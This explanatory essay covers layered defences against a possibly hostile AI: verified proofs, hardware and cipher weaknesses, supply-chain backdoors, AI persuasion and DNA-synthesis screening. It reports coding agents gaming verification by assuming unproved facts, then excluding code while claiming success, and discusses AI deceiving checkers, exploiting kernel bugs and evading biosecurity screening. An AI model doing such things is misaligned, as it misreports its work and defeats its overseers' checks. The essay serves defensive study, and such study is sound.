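People can use a machine-checked proof without trusting its author, because the checker examines only the steps. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no person could read that much, but Lean's developers ran it through the checker and expressed full confidence in it the next day. A sound checker would still accept only valid steps if the author were a misaligned AI trying to deceive people.

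The AI could instead cheat by proving something true but useless. In the list example, a checker would accept a proof that "if n is less than 0, the program never reads outside the list", but no list has fewer than 0 entries. A person, or a tool that the AI does not control, therefore has to check the theorem's wording, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians, warns that AI-written Lean code needs such checks before anyone relies on it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code, and nobody had yet done these checks systematically.

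Philipp's agents cheated in this way without anyone asking them to. When one agent could not prove some required facts, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent began excluding code from verification instead. He could not ban exclusions completely, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be outside the proof. A human reviewer caught the unproved assumptions, and human review remains part of the defence against improper exclusions.

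Honest mistakes in a specification are harder to notice. An agent wrote both a program for SSH, a system for secure remote login, and the program's specification, which a person reviewed. The agent swapped two items in the calculation of encryption keys, but every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order. The error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used independent version of SSH. Testing against independent software is therefore valuable even when every proof is valid.

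Specifications for software are also much longer than most mathematical statements. Fisher and colleagues suggest this is one reason seL4 took so much more work than CompCert. A compiler's specification is short because it only requires the output program to behave as the input program specifies, but a microkernel has many functions and each needs its own description. The xv6 theorem about "hello world" avoids this problem, since people can judge a statement about what appears on the screen without reading the specification of every underlying function.

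The checker can also have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two accounts of flaws in its kernel, and AI agents have been very good at finding such flaws. A hostile AI that found one first could use it to "prove" something false. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that, in response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command checks a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four under close human supervision, along with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Because a compiler bug could still break this kernel, the developers also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

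Checking a proof with several kernels is a good use of layered defence, because kernels written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share a programming mistake. The verified kernel checks Lean's entire main library of mathematics in about 100 seconds, so the extra checks take little time. However, they don't protect against a bad specification, since every kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

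### The debate about provably safe systems

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose extending this approach from software to AI itself, and to the machines that AI might misuse. They argue that people cannot rely on testing an AI much more intelligent than themselves, but that even such an AI cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They therefore propose that people write down their safety requirements and accept only systems that come with a proof of meeting them. AI would do the hard work of finding the proofs, and simple checkers would verify them.

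They suggest using a neural network, whose workings are hard to understand, to discover a method, then extracting it as ordinary code that people can verify. They also want hardware that runs only programs with the required proof. They consider this the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI.

Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that most of the feared harms happen in the physical world, which has no complete specification. A proof about a physical system only covers a model of it. Dickson argues that for the greatest dangers, an adequate model would be too complex to build and people could not measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon. A physical device is also harder to check than a file, because someone has to inspect the device to know that it matches the design in the proof.

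Nobody can prove that a machine that makes DNA to order will never make anything harmful, because nobody can predict what every possible sequence would do in a living body. Proving that the machine runs only approved software doesn't require that prediction, because it is a question about computing.

One reply is that safety does not require a perfect model. Engineers calculate the worst load a bridge should face and add a margin, without predicting the movement of every atom. Similarly, a DNA machine could make only sequences on an approved list. That rule is easy to specify, though it would frustrate researchers who need new sequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, takes a more modest position. It calls for a proof relative to an explicit model of the world, and allows that proof to give an upper limit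 on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

These replies work where people understand the physical system well and can leave a generous margin. They work less well against an intelligent opponent, who can look for situations that the model leaves out. The HACMS red team, for example, crashed a ground vehicle by exploiting a poor model of its brakes, which supports Dickson's objection. But his objection hardly affects seL4's isolation of one program from another, because this depends on few physical assumptions, and the developers have listed them.

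Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is therefore strongest for computers and for simple limits on machines. Applying it to advanced AI also requires an exact definition of harm and a way to extract verifiable code from large neural networks, a problem that is still unsolved. Engineers can improve a model of a vehicle's brakes by measuring how quickly the vehicle stops, but they have no comparable measurement for everything an AI might do in a society of billions of people.

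## Hardware, ciphers, suppliers and people

A proof about software holds only if the processor and memory behave as the proof assumes. A secure system also needs ciphers that attackers cannot break, installed programs that match the code people checked, and staff who do not let an intruder in. An attacker who cannot find a flaw in verified code can attack any of these instead.

### Processors that leak and memory that changes

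Spectre, a processor flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2018, comes from a method of making chips faster. When a program has to check something, such as whether an entry lies inside a list, the processor guesses the result, runs ahead, and discards the work if the guess was wrong. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can time how long the processor takes to fetch various items and infer what the discarded work touched, which may reveal a password or an encryption key.

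Even a program proven never to read outside its list can do so while the processor is acting on a wrong guess. The proof is still valid for its model of the processor, in which discarded work has no effect. Spectre uses a side channel, a way to learn secrets from the side effects of a computation, such as the time or power it takes.

Browser makers responded by running websites in separate processes, so that an attacker's page shares memory with fewer secrets. Programmers of encryption software try to write code that takes the same time whatever the key is. At sensitive points, operating systems can also stop the processor from running instructions before it confirms they are needed, but this slows it down. These measures close known channels, but researchers have kept finding new ones. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing.

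Rowhammer breaks an even more basic assumption, that memory keeps what a program wrote. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change their bits. They produced errors in 110 of 129 memory modules. A program can therefore alter data it has no permission to touch, and in 2015 Google researchers used the effect to take over an operating system's kernel.

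Manufacturers added circuits designed to detect such an attack and refresh the threatened rows. In 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google got past these circuits on all 15 recent modules they tested from the manufacturer SK Hynix. A memory standard updated in 2024 allows chips to count the accesses to every row. Counting is a more promising defence because it does not depend on recognising the attacker's pattern.

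### Checking a chip

Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a chip's design meets its specification. Intel set aside $475 million to replace faulty Pentium processors after a division error became public in 1994, and chip makers have since relied much more on proofs for arithmetic circuits. By 2009, Intel had replaced much of the testing of one processor's calculating core with formal verification. Outsiders can also examine open designs such as OpenTitan, a small chip that checks a computer's firmware at startup.

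A factory or supplier could alter a chip after engineers have verified its design. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a chip with a backdoor that needed as little as one extra logic gate. The backdoor stays inactive until a rare series of operations triggers it, so ordinary tests are very unlikely to reveal it.

The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang developed IRIS (Infra-Red, In-Situ) to let owners look inside their chips without destroying them. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so if the manufacturer leaves the back of the chip exposed, the owner can photograph the circuits through it with a modified camera. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) treats IRIS as a starting point and expects that factories for critical parts will eventually have verification built into their production lines.

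IRIS cannot show details much smaller than the wavelength of the light, about a thousandth of a millimetre, and modern transistors are far smaller. It could reveal a large addition, such as a hidden second processor, but probably not the Michigan backdoor. Examining a chip with an electron microscope reveals much more but usually destroys it, so a buyer can check only a sample this way. If a supplier has altered 1% of a large batch, examining 300 random chips gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. Sampling does not help much if the supplier alters a single chip for a chosen victim. Buyers can make such an attack harder by choosing chips at random from shops, or by running critical calculations on chips from two unrelated manufacturers and comparing the answers.

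### Problems that people believe are hard

Ciphers scramble data so only someone with the right key can read it. Digital signatures, which rely on similar mathematics, show who sent a message or published a program. Cryptographers measure the strength of both in bits. Breaking a cipher with 128-bit security requires about 2^128 steps. A billion computers, each doing a billion steps per second, would take about ten trillion years to do that.

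Nobody has proved that an attacker needs that many steps. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers when only their product is known. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains that for many such systems, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. But nobody knows how hard that problem is. People trust that it is hard because experts have looked for a fast method for decades without finding one.

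In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two assumptions that computer scientists had trusted for similar reasons. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The usual method takes about n^2 steps, and computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network (APSP), the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

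For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before counting the new method's overheads. No widely deployed cipher relies on either assumption, and a 1% saving would not endanger one that did. As Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a cipher. But the refutation weakens the argument that an assumption must be safe because experts have failed to overturn it.

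AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, this 25-year-old conjecture held that some problems can be solved only by trying nearly every possible solution. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which about two dozen cryptographers formed in November 2026, mentions new attacks based on this refutation. The attacks slightly reduce how fast an attacker's work grows with key size for some ciphers designed to resist quantum computers.

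### What AI has weakened and what still stands

The clearest AI success against a proposed cipher so far is an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST was considering. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken HAWK. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* says that experts had reviewed the scheme for over two years, while the model's work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. One AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to exploit it. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project.

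Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the attack cut the work of breaking HAWK's small test version from about 2^64 steps, which is impractical, to 2^38, which takes a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. Aumasson (2026) notes in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the security of a version meant for real use fell from 128 bits to at most 108, which is still impractical to break.

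Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, by a factor of 200 to 800. AES with 128-bit keys scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on only seven. Aumasson considers it perhaps more significant that the model found nothing stronger. The full cipher has now withstood a capable new kind of attacker, which is some evidence of its strength, though a later model may do better.

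RSA has weakened mainly at key sizes that people should no longer use. In October, Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) described an attack developed by academic researchers who wrote all their code by hand. It forges signatures for 1,024-bit keys in about 2^65 steps, whereas finding a key's prime factors would take about 2^80. The attacker first needs temporary access to a service that signs raw data, which common signature systems do not offer. One of the researchers, Nadia Heninger, said AI would "almost certainly" reduce the resources the attack needs.

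A month later, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers in California and France, made the best attack on one kind of 1,024-bit signature 1,600 times more efficient. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that this does not threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more, which banks and messaging services use. AI can also make known attacks cheaper without new mathematics. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that an engineer used AI coding agents to help find the prime factors of an 862-bit number for about $414,000, and cut the cost of the main step about tenfold.

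ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main replacements for RSA designed to resist quantum computers, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum attack on some of these problems. The work required grows far more slowly with one measure of size than anyone had expected, but it starts from an enormous base, and the standards fix that measure at 256. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Older attacks need much less work and are already impractical.

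The attack still matters because it exploits the regular structure that makes these lattices efficient, and CIRG expects improved attacks soon. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raise its confidence in unstructured ones, which make slower ciphers.

### The warning about elliptic curves

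On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant ciphers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some ciphers now in use, but did not say which. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie a large share of the internet's signatures and key exchanges. He thinks these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. The NSA's list of ciphers to look for includes them but leaves out RSA and larger curves. Hurst is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already preferred RSA and the larger curves.

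Google and Mozilla acted the next day. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome will show a full-page warning for sites whose certificates depend on an authority that uses P-256, the most common of these curves. A certificate is a signed statement that a site is what it appears to be. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key.

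Mozilla's cryptographers had not learned the details either. In statements quoted by *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), they presume that someone has made a substantial advance against at least one widely used system, and say it could be an "immediate but narrow threat" from well-funded states to valuable targets. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "no immediate threat". None of this establishes that anyone can break P-256. But Google probably considers the risk serious, because the 15-week deadline will disrupt many websites.

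Replacing a cipher is hard. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found the P-256 curve in 16 of the 19 root keys that secure caller ID in the United States, and in 21 of the 24 for mobile driving licences. Some chips have a signature check built in. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, owners may be unable to update such hardware and have to replace it. A new cipher also cannot protect messages encrypted with the old one that an attacker has already stored to decrypt later.

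CIRG recommends combining ciphers based on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace any one of them quickly. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)* describes combining ML-KEM with X25519, an elliptic-curve method. Two computers agree on a separate secret with each method and mix both secrets into the final key, so an attacker has to break both methods. Valsorda suspects that X25519 is weakened too. If he is right, the combination now relies mostly on ML-KEM, but it is still safer than either method alone.

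Not every attacker would use a broken cipher. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says attackers very rarely target the mathematics and usually target the software that implements it. That is a good reason to repair the software first, but the expert is describing human attackers, who had little hope of finding new mathematics for $100,000.

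### Compilers, suppliers and the xz backdoor

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why reading a program's source code is not enough to show that it is safe. An attacker can alter a compiler in two ways. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the alterations from the source. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, yet every new version of the compiler will pass the backdoor on.

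David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the final result with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code.

If the suspect compiler has not been altered, the two results should be identical, because programs that behave the same way produced both from the same source. An altered compiler gives a different result unless the second compiler contains a matching alteration. The test still works if the second compiler is slow and has other faults. Proofs about compiled code are another way to avoid the need to trust the compiler.

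The test requires reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same file. Independent groups can then check that the program a supplier distributes matches its public source. More than 90% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, now pass such checks.

In 2024, attackers put a backdoor into xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work for more than two years. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired volunteer maintainer to accept help, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. Two releases then contained hidden code that would have let the attackers run commands on many servers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins on his test system took about half a second too long. By then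 it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

Reproducible builds alone would not have caught the attack, because anyone who compiled the released archive would have got the same malicious program. Part of the attack was in that archive but not in the public code repository, so comparing the two would have exposed the difference. The rest of the hidden code was in the repository, disguised as test files. Paying maintainers would also have helped, because the attackers exploited the same exhaustion that Glasswing's reports have made worse. A hostile AI could patiently pose as a helpful volunteer in hundreds of projects at once.

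### What an air gap stops

An air-gapped computer has no network connection to the outside world. Attackers can't scan for it, log in remotely or send data out, so those searching for PHP2Shell could not have reached an air-gapped server.

Stuxnet crossed the air gap around the computers that controlled Iran's centrifuges, most likely on USB drives or engineers' laptops. The security company Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that the attackers infected companies likely to pass Stuxnet on. The attackers signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese technology companies, so Windows accepted those parts as genuine. At least one version showed the plant's operators recordings of normal readings while it interfered with the equipment.

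The air gap did make the attack much harder. The attackers could not steer Stuxnet once it was inside, so they had to program it in advance with what their spies had learned about the plant. AI may make such attacks easier. If a capable model could run on the infected machines, it could analyze the plant and adapt without instructions from outside.

Defenders also have to carry updates across the air gap, and each update could bring malware with it. A data diode, which physically allows data to flow in only one direction, can send readings out of a plant without letting commands in. It works well for monitoring, but staff still need strict rules about USB drives and laptops.

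### How well AI deceives people

Phishing messages trick people into giving away a password or running a malicious program. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested AI-written ones on 101 volunteers. The AI searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a personal email. About 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, while 12% clicked the link in ordinary spam. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI could have been 20 percentage points better or worse than the experts, but it was clearly better than spam.

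Other tests gave different rates. In 2025, Reuters worked with Heiding to send chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, tested AI phishing attacks against those of its own experts on its customers' staff. The AI was 31% less effective than the experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt benefits from such findings, but the improvement is plausible. Today's models are much stronger than any used in these tests.

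AI can also persuade people in conversation. In the international safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had 1,242 people take a quiz while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into right or wrong answers. The human persuaders could earn bonuses, yet people followed the AI's advice about 7.6 percentage points more often. The AI was more persuasive even when it argued for wrong answers.

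The largest experiment, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Models became up to 51% more persuasive with additional training and up to 27% more persuasive with instructions on how to argue. Models that made more factual claims changed more minds, but the more persuasive versions also made more false claims. Both experiments involved brief, low-stakes conversations, so we can't infer from them whether an AI could persuade an engineer to disable a safety system. Still, the results make it hard to share Peterson and colleagues' confidence that people would not be so gullible.

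Training people to be careful does not help much. In a 2025 study at UC San Diego Health, about 19,500 employees received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. The failure rate was only 1.7% lower among employees who received training than among those who did not.

Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and warns them about manipulation. A very strong persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly weaker AI. This could help, since spotting a false claim is often easier than inventing a persuasive one. But people would have to trust the assistant, and an attacker who compromised it would gain a very persuasive tool.

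### Rules that still work when someone is fooled

A hardware login key is a small device that proves who its owner is. The website sends a random challenge, and the key signs it together with the site's address, using a secret that never leaves the device. If an employee tries to log in at a fake site without noticing that it is fake, the signature contains the fake address and the real site will reject it.

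In 2019, researchers from Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego, published the share of attacks that different login checks had blocked:

| Extra login check | Mass phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware key | 100% | 100% |

Despite the 100% figure, attackers can get around the keys by persuading a help desk to reset an account. Criminals who attacked the British retailer Marks & Spencer in 2025 got in by impersonating someone, and the company expected to lose about £300 million in profit. Malicious software can also take over a session after the owner has logged in. Most of these keys, which are among the best defences against phishing, sign with P-256, so the doubts about that curve apply to them too.

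Requiring two people to approve an action protects against one of them making a mistake. If an attacker can fool each person 20% of the time and the two judge independently, both will approve a fraudulent payment only 4% of the time. If both join the same fake video call, the chance may be close to 20%. In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a call with fake versions of his colleagues. A second approver should therefore confirm the request separately, for example by calling a number already on file. Two copies of one AI model would make poor approvers, because the same argument would probably fool both.

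Enforced delays give people time to discover a fraud before it becomes irreversible. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. A delay works even against a very persuasive attacker if nobody can talk the bank into skipping it and someone checks the payment in the meantime.

Delays are harder to apply to software updates. The xz backdoor came to light about five weeks after the first malicious release, so organisations that waited six weeks before installing new versions would have avoided it, as long as others had installed it sooner and noticed the problem. But the same wait would have left PHP servers open to a publicly known attack. An organisation can exempt urgent security patches, but an attacker who controls a supplier can label a malicious update as urgent. The exemption therefore needs a safeguard, such as a second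 person who compares the patch with the public source code before anyone installs it.

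## Keeping dangerous biological agents out of reach

The best time to stop a biological attack is before release, because nobody can patch the human body and a pathogen spreads by itself. Unlike an attack on software, which needs only a computer, a biological attack needs physical materials, equipment and skilled laboratory work, and defenders can intervene at each of these points.

Governments already restrict some materials. In the United States, laboratories must register before they can hold certain pathogens, and staff with access must pass a security check. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls DNA synthesis, the making of DNA to order, a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. Controls on materials matter more if AI weakens the other main barrier, expertise.

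### Trials with beginners

In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks with a harmless virus, which stood in for the work of building a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

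The study's main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

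So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result is better evidence against the very large effect that many people had expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

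The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attack would be harder than the trial. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and today's models are much stronger.

AI helps beginners far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a beginner, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported in December 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure.

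These results are compatible with Active Site's, because a beginner can get a good plan from an AI and still contaminate the cells. Laboratory robots may make hands-on skill less important. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which a robot followed AI-written instructions and assembled the intended DNA.

### Tests of the 2026 models

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than any human expert on all four knowledge tests. It scored 68% on one that covers details only a handful of specialists in the world know. SecureBio's scientists found the model meaningfully helpful to experts, but said it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. Now that models beat every expert on such tests, higher scores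 are little help in judging how much more dangerous the next model will be.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known biological or chemical weapon. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the first threshold, as a precaution, and concluded that it had not crossed the second.

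Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. None rated it the equal of a world-leading expert. It gave overoptimistic plans, presented guesses as figures and made some errors of a factor of ten or more. People who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward.

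Another of Anthropic's exercises was less reassuring because the model largely made up for missing expertise. Five teams used it to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

The newest assessment covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its finding that no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, and that work done with the weaker Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 days without it. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the second threshold, but objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would cross it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*,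 a critique of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, calls for independent risk assessments. Both criticisms are fair, since a company that profits from releasing a model should not be the only judge of whether it crosses an undefined threshold.

OpenAI rates its latest biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, as "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds for "High" in three of four tests, after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer.

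Nobody can ethically test making and releasing a weapon from start to finish, so all these judgements rest on substitute tests. The evidence suggests that AI substantially improves beginners' knowledge and planning, and saves experts a useful amount of time. It is much less certain how far this raises the chance of a successful attack, because the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

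### How a company checks a DNA order

Many laboratories buy DNA online from specialised companies. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who works for one of these companies, describes how they check orders and customers, a process called synthesis screening. Software first compares the ordered sequence with lists of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

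People have to review the matches because many come from legitimate orders. Dangerous organisms share genes with harmless relatives, and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. The reviews cost money and delay orders. Gammack complains that companies that skip them can win customers from companies that do them.

The comparison also creates a privacy problem. A customer's sequence may be a valuable trade secret, while a complete list of hazards could help an attacker decide what to make. SecureDNA, a free screening system, uses cryptography to protect both. The provider's computer divides the order into pieces and converts each piece into a number, x. It then works as follows:

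1. The provider's computer chooses a random number r and sends x^r to a group of key servers.
2. The key servers raise this to a secret power k and return x^(rk). Each server holds only part of k, so no single server can calculate the answer alone.
3. The provider's computer removes r, which leaves x^k.
4. It sends x^k to a database that holds h^k for every hazard h on the list. If x^k matches an entry, the piece is on the list.

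The calculations use arithmetic in which nobody knows a fast way to compute x from x^k without the key. The key servers receive only x^r, which looks random because r is random. Anyone who copied the database would get only scrambled entries. The key servers also limit the number of requests, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by guessing. This protection depends on unproved mathematical assumptions, as most encryption does.

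Carsten Baum and colleagues (2024) tested SecureDNA on 67 million letters of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China, so the method works at a commercial scale. However, a provider cannot check a secret list for mistakes and has to trust the people who maintain it.

### Proteins that AI has redesigned

A list of known hazards works less well against sequences unlike any on it. Many dangerous genes carry instructions for making a protein, such as a toxin. AI can now propose proteins with quite different sequences that might do the same job.

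Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested how well screening software detects AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that they generated more than 75,000 variants and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the software, which missed thousands of them. The researchers worked with four DNA companies on patches, which the companies installed. The patched software caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

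The researchers ran the study entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Many of the variants would probably have been useless. In a related study with harmless proteins, AI tools could not reliably redesign a protein so that it kept working and also escaped detection. That result is reassuring about the tools of 2025, but AI has improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models can now design proteins without specialised biology software. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the models' designs showed signs of attaching to all five intended targets.

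AI agents have also become better at defeating screening. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards got past one commercial screening program on most attempts, though by a method that would be inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a similar test with ten targets, and the model met every criterion for only one. Anthropic doubts that this test is very informative about real attacks, because the grading can pass designs that would not work and fail some that would.

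Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, says many current methods may be inadequate without further updates. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, expect better software to restore much of the protection, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped. Wittmann and colleagues showed that developers can patch screening software, but developers will have to keep patching it as AI improves, and providers will have to install each update.

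### Whether providers follow the rules

Screening software works only if providers use it properly. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered genetic material that they thought screening should have stopped from 38 providers. They reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped it. The result shows that having a screening policy may not stop a determined customer. The providers were not necessarily breaking any law, since screening was largely voluntary.

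Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% screen, each of these catches a dangerous order 90% of the time, and an attacker chooses providers at random. The first order then has a 72% chance of being refused. If nothing happens after a refusal, the attacker can try again, and the chance that five providers in a row refuse is only about 19%. Reporting suspicious orders is therefore almost as important as refusing them, because the attacker may have only one try if every refusal leads to a prompt investigation.

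An attacker may not choose a provider at random. Anyone who knew which providers did not screen orders could buy from one of those, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it hard to tell which providers might let an order through.

### What the law requires

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that American companies began screening voluntarily after scientists built a virus from chemicals in 2002. In 2024 the government published a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a 2025 presidential order required officials to revise or replace it.

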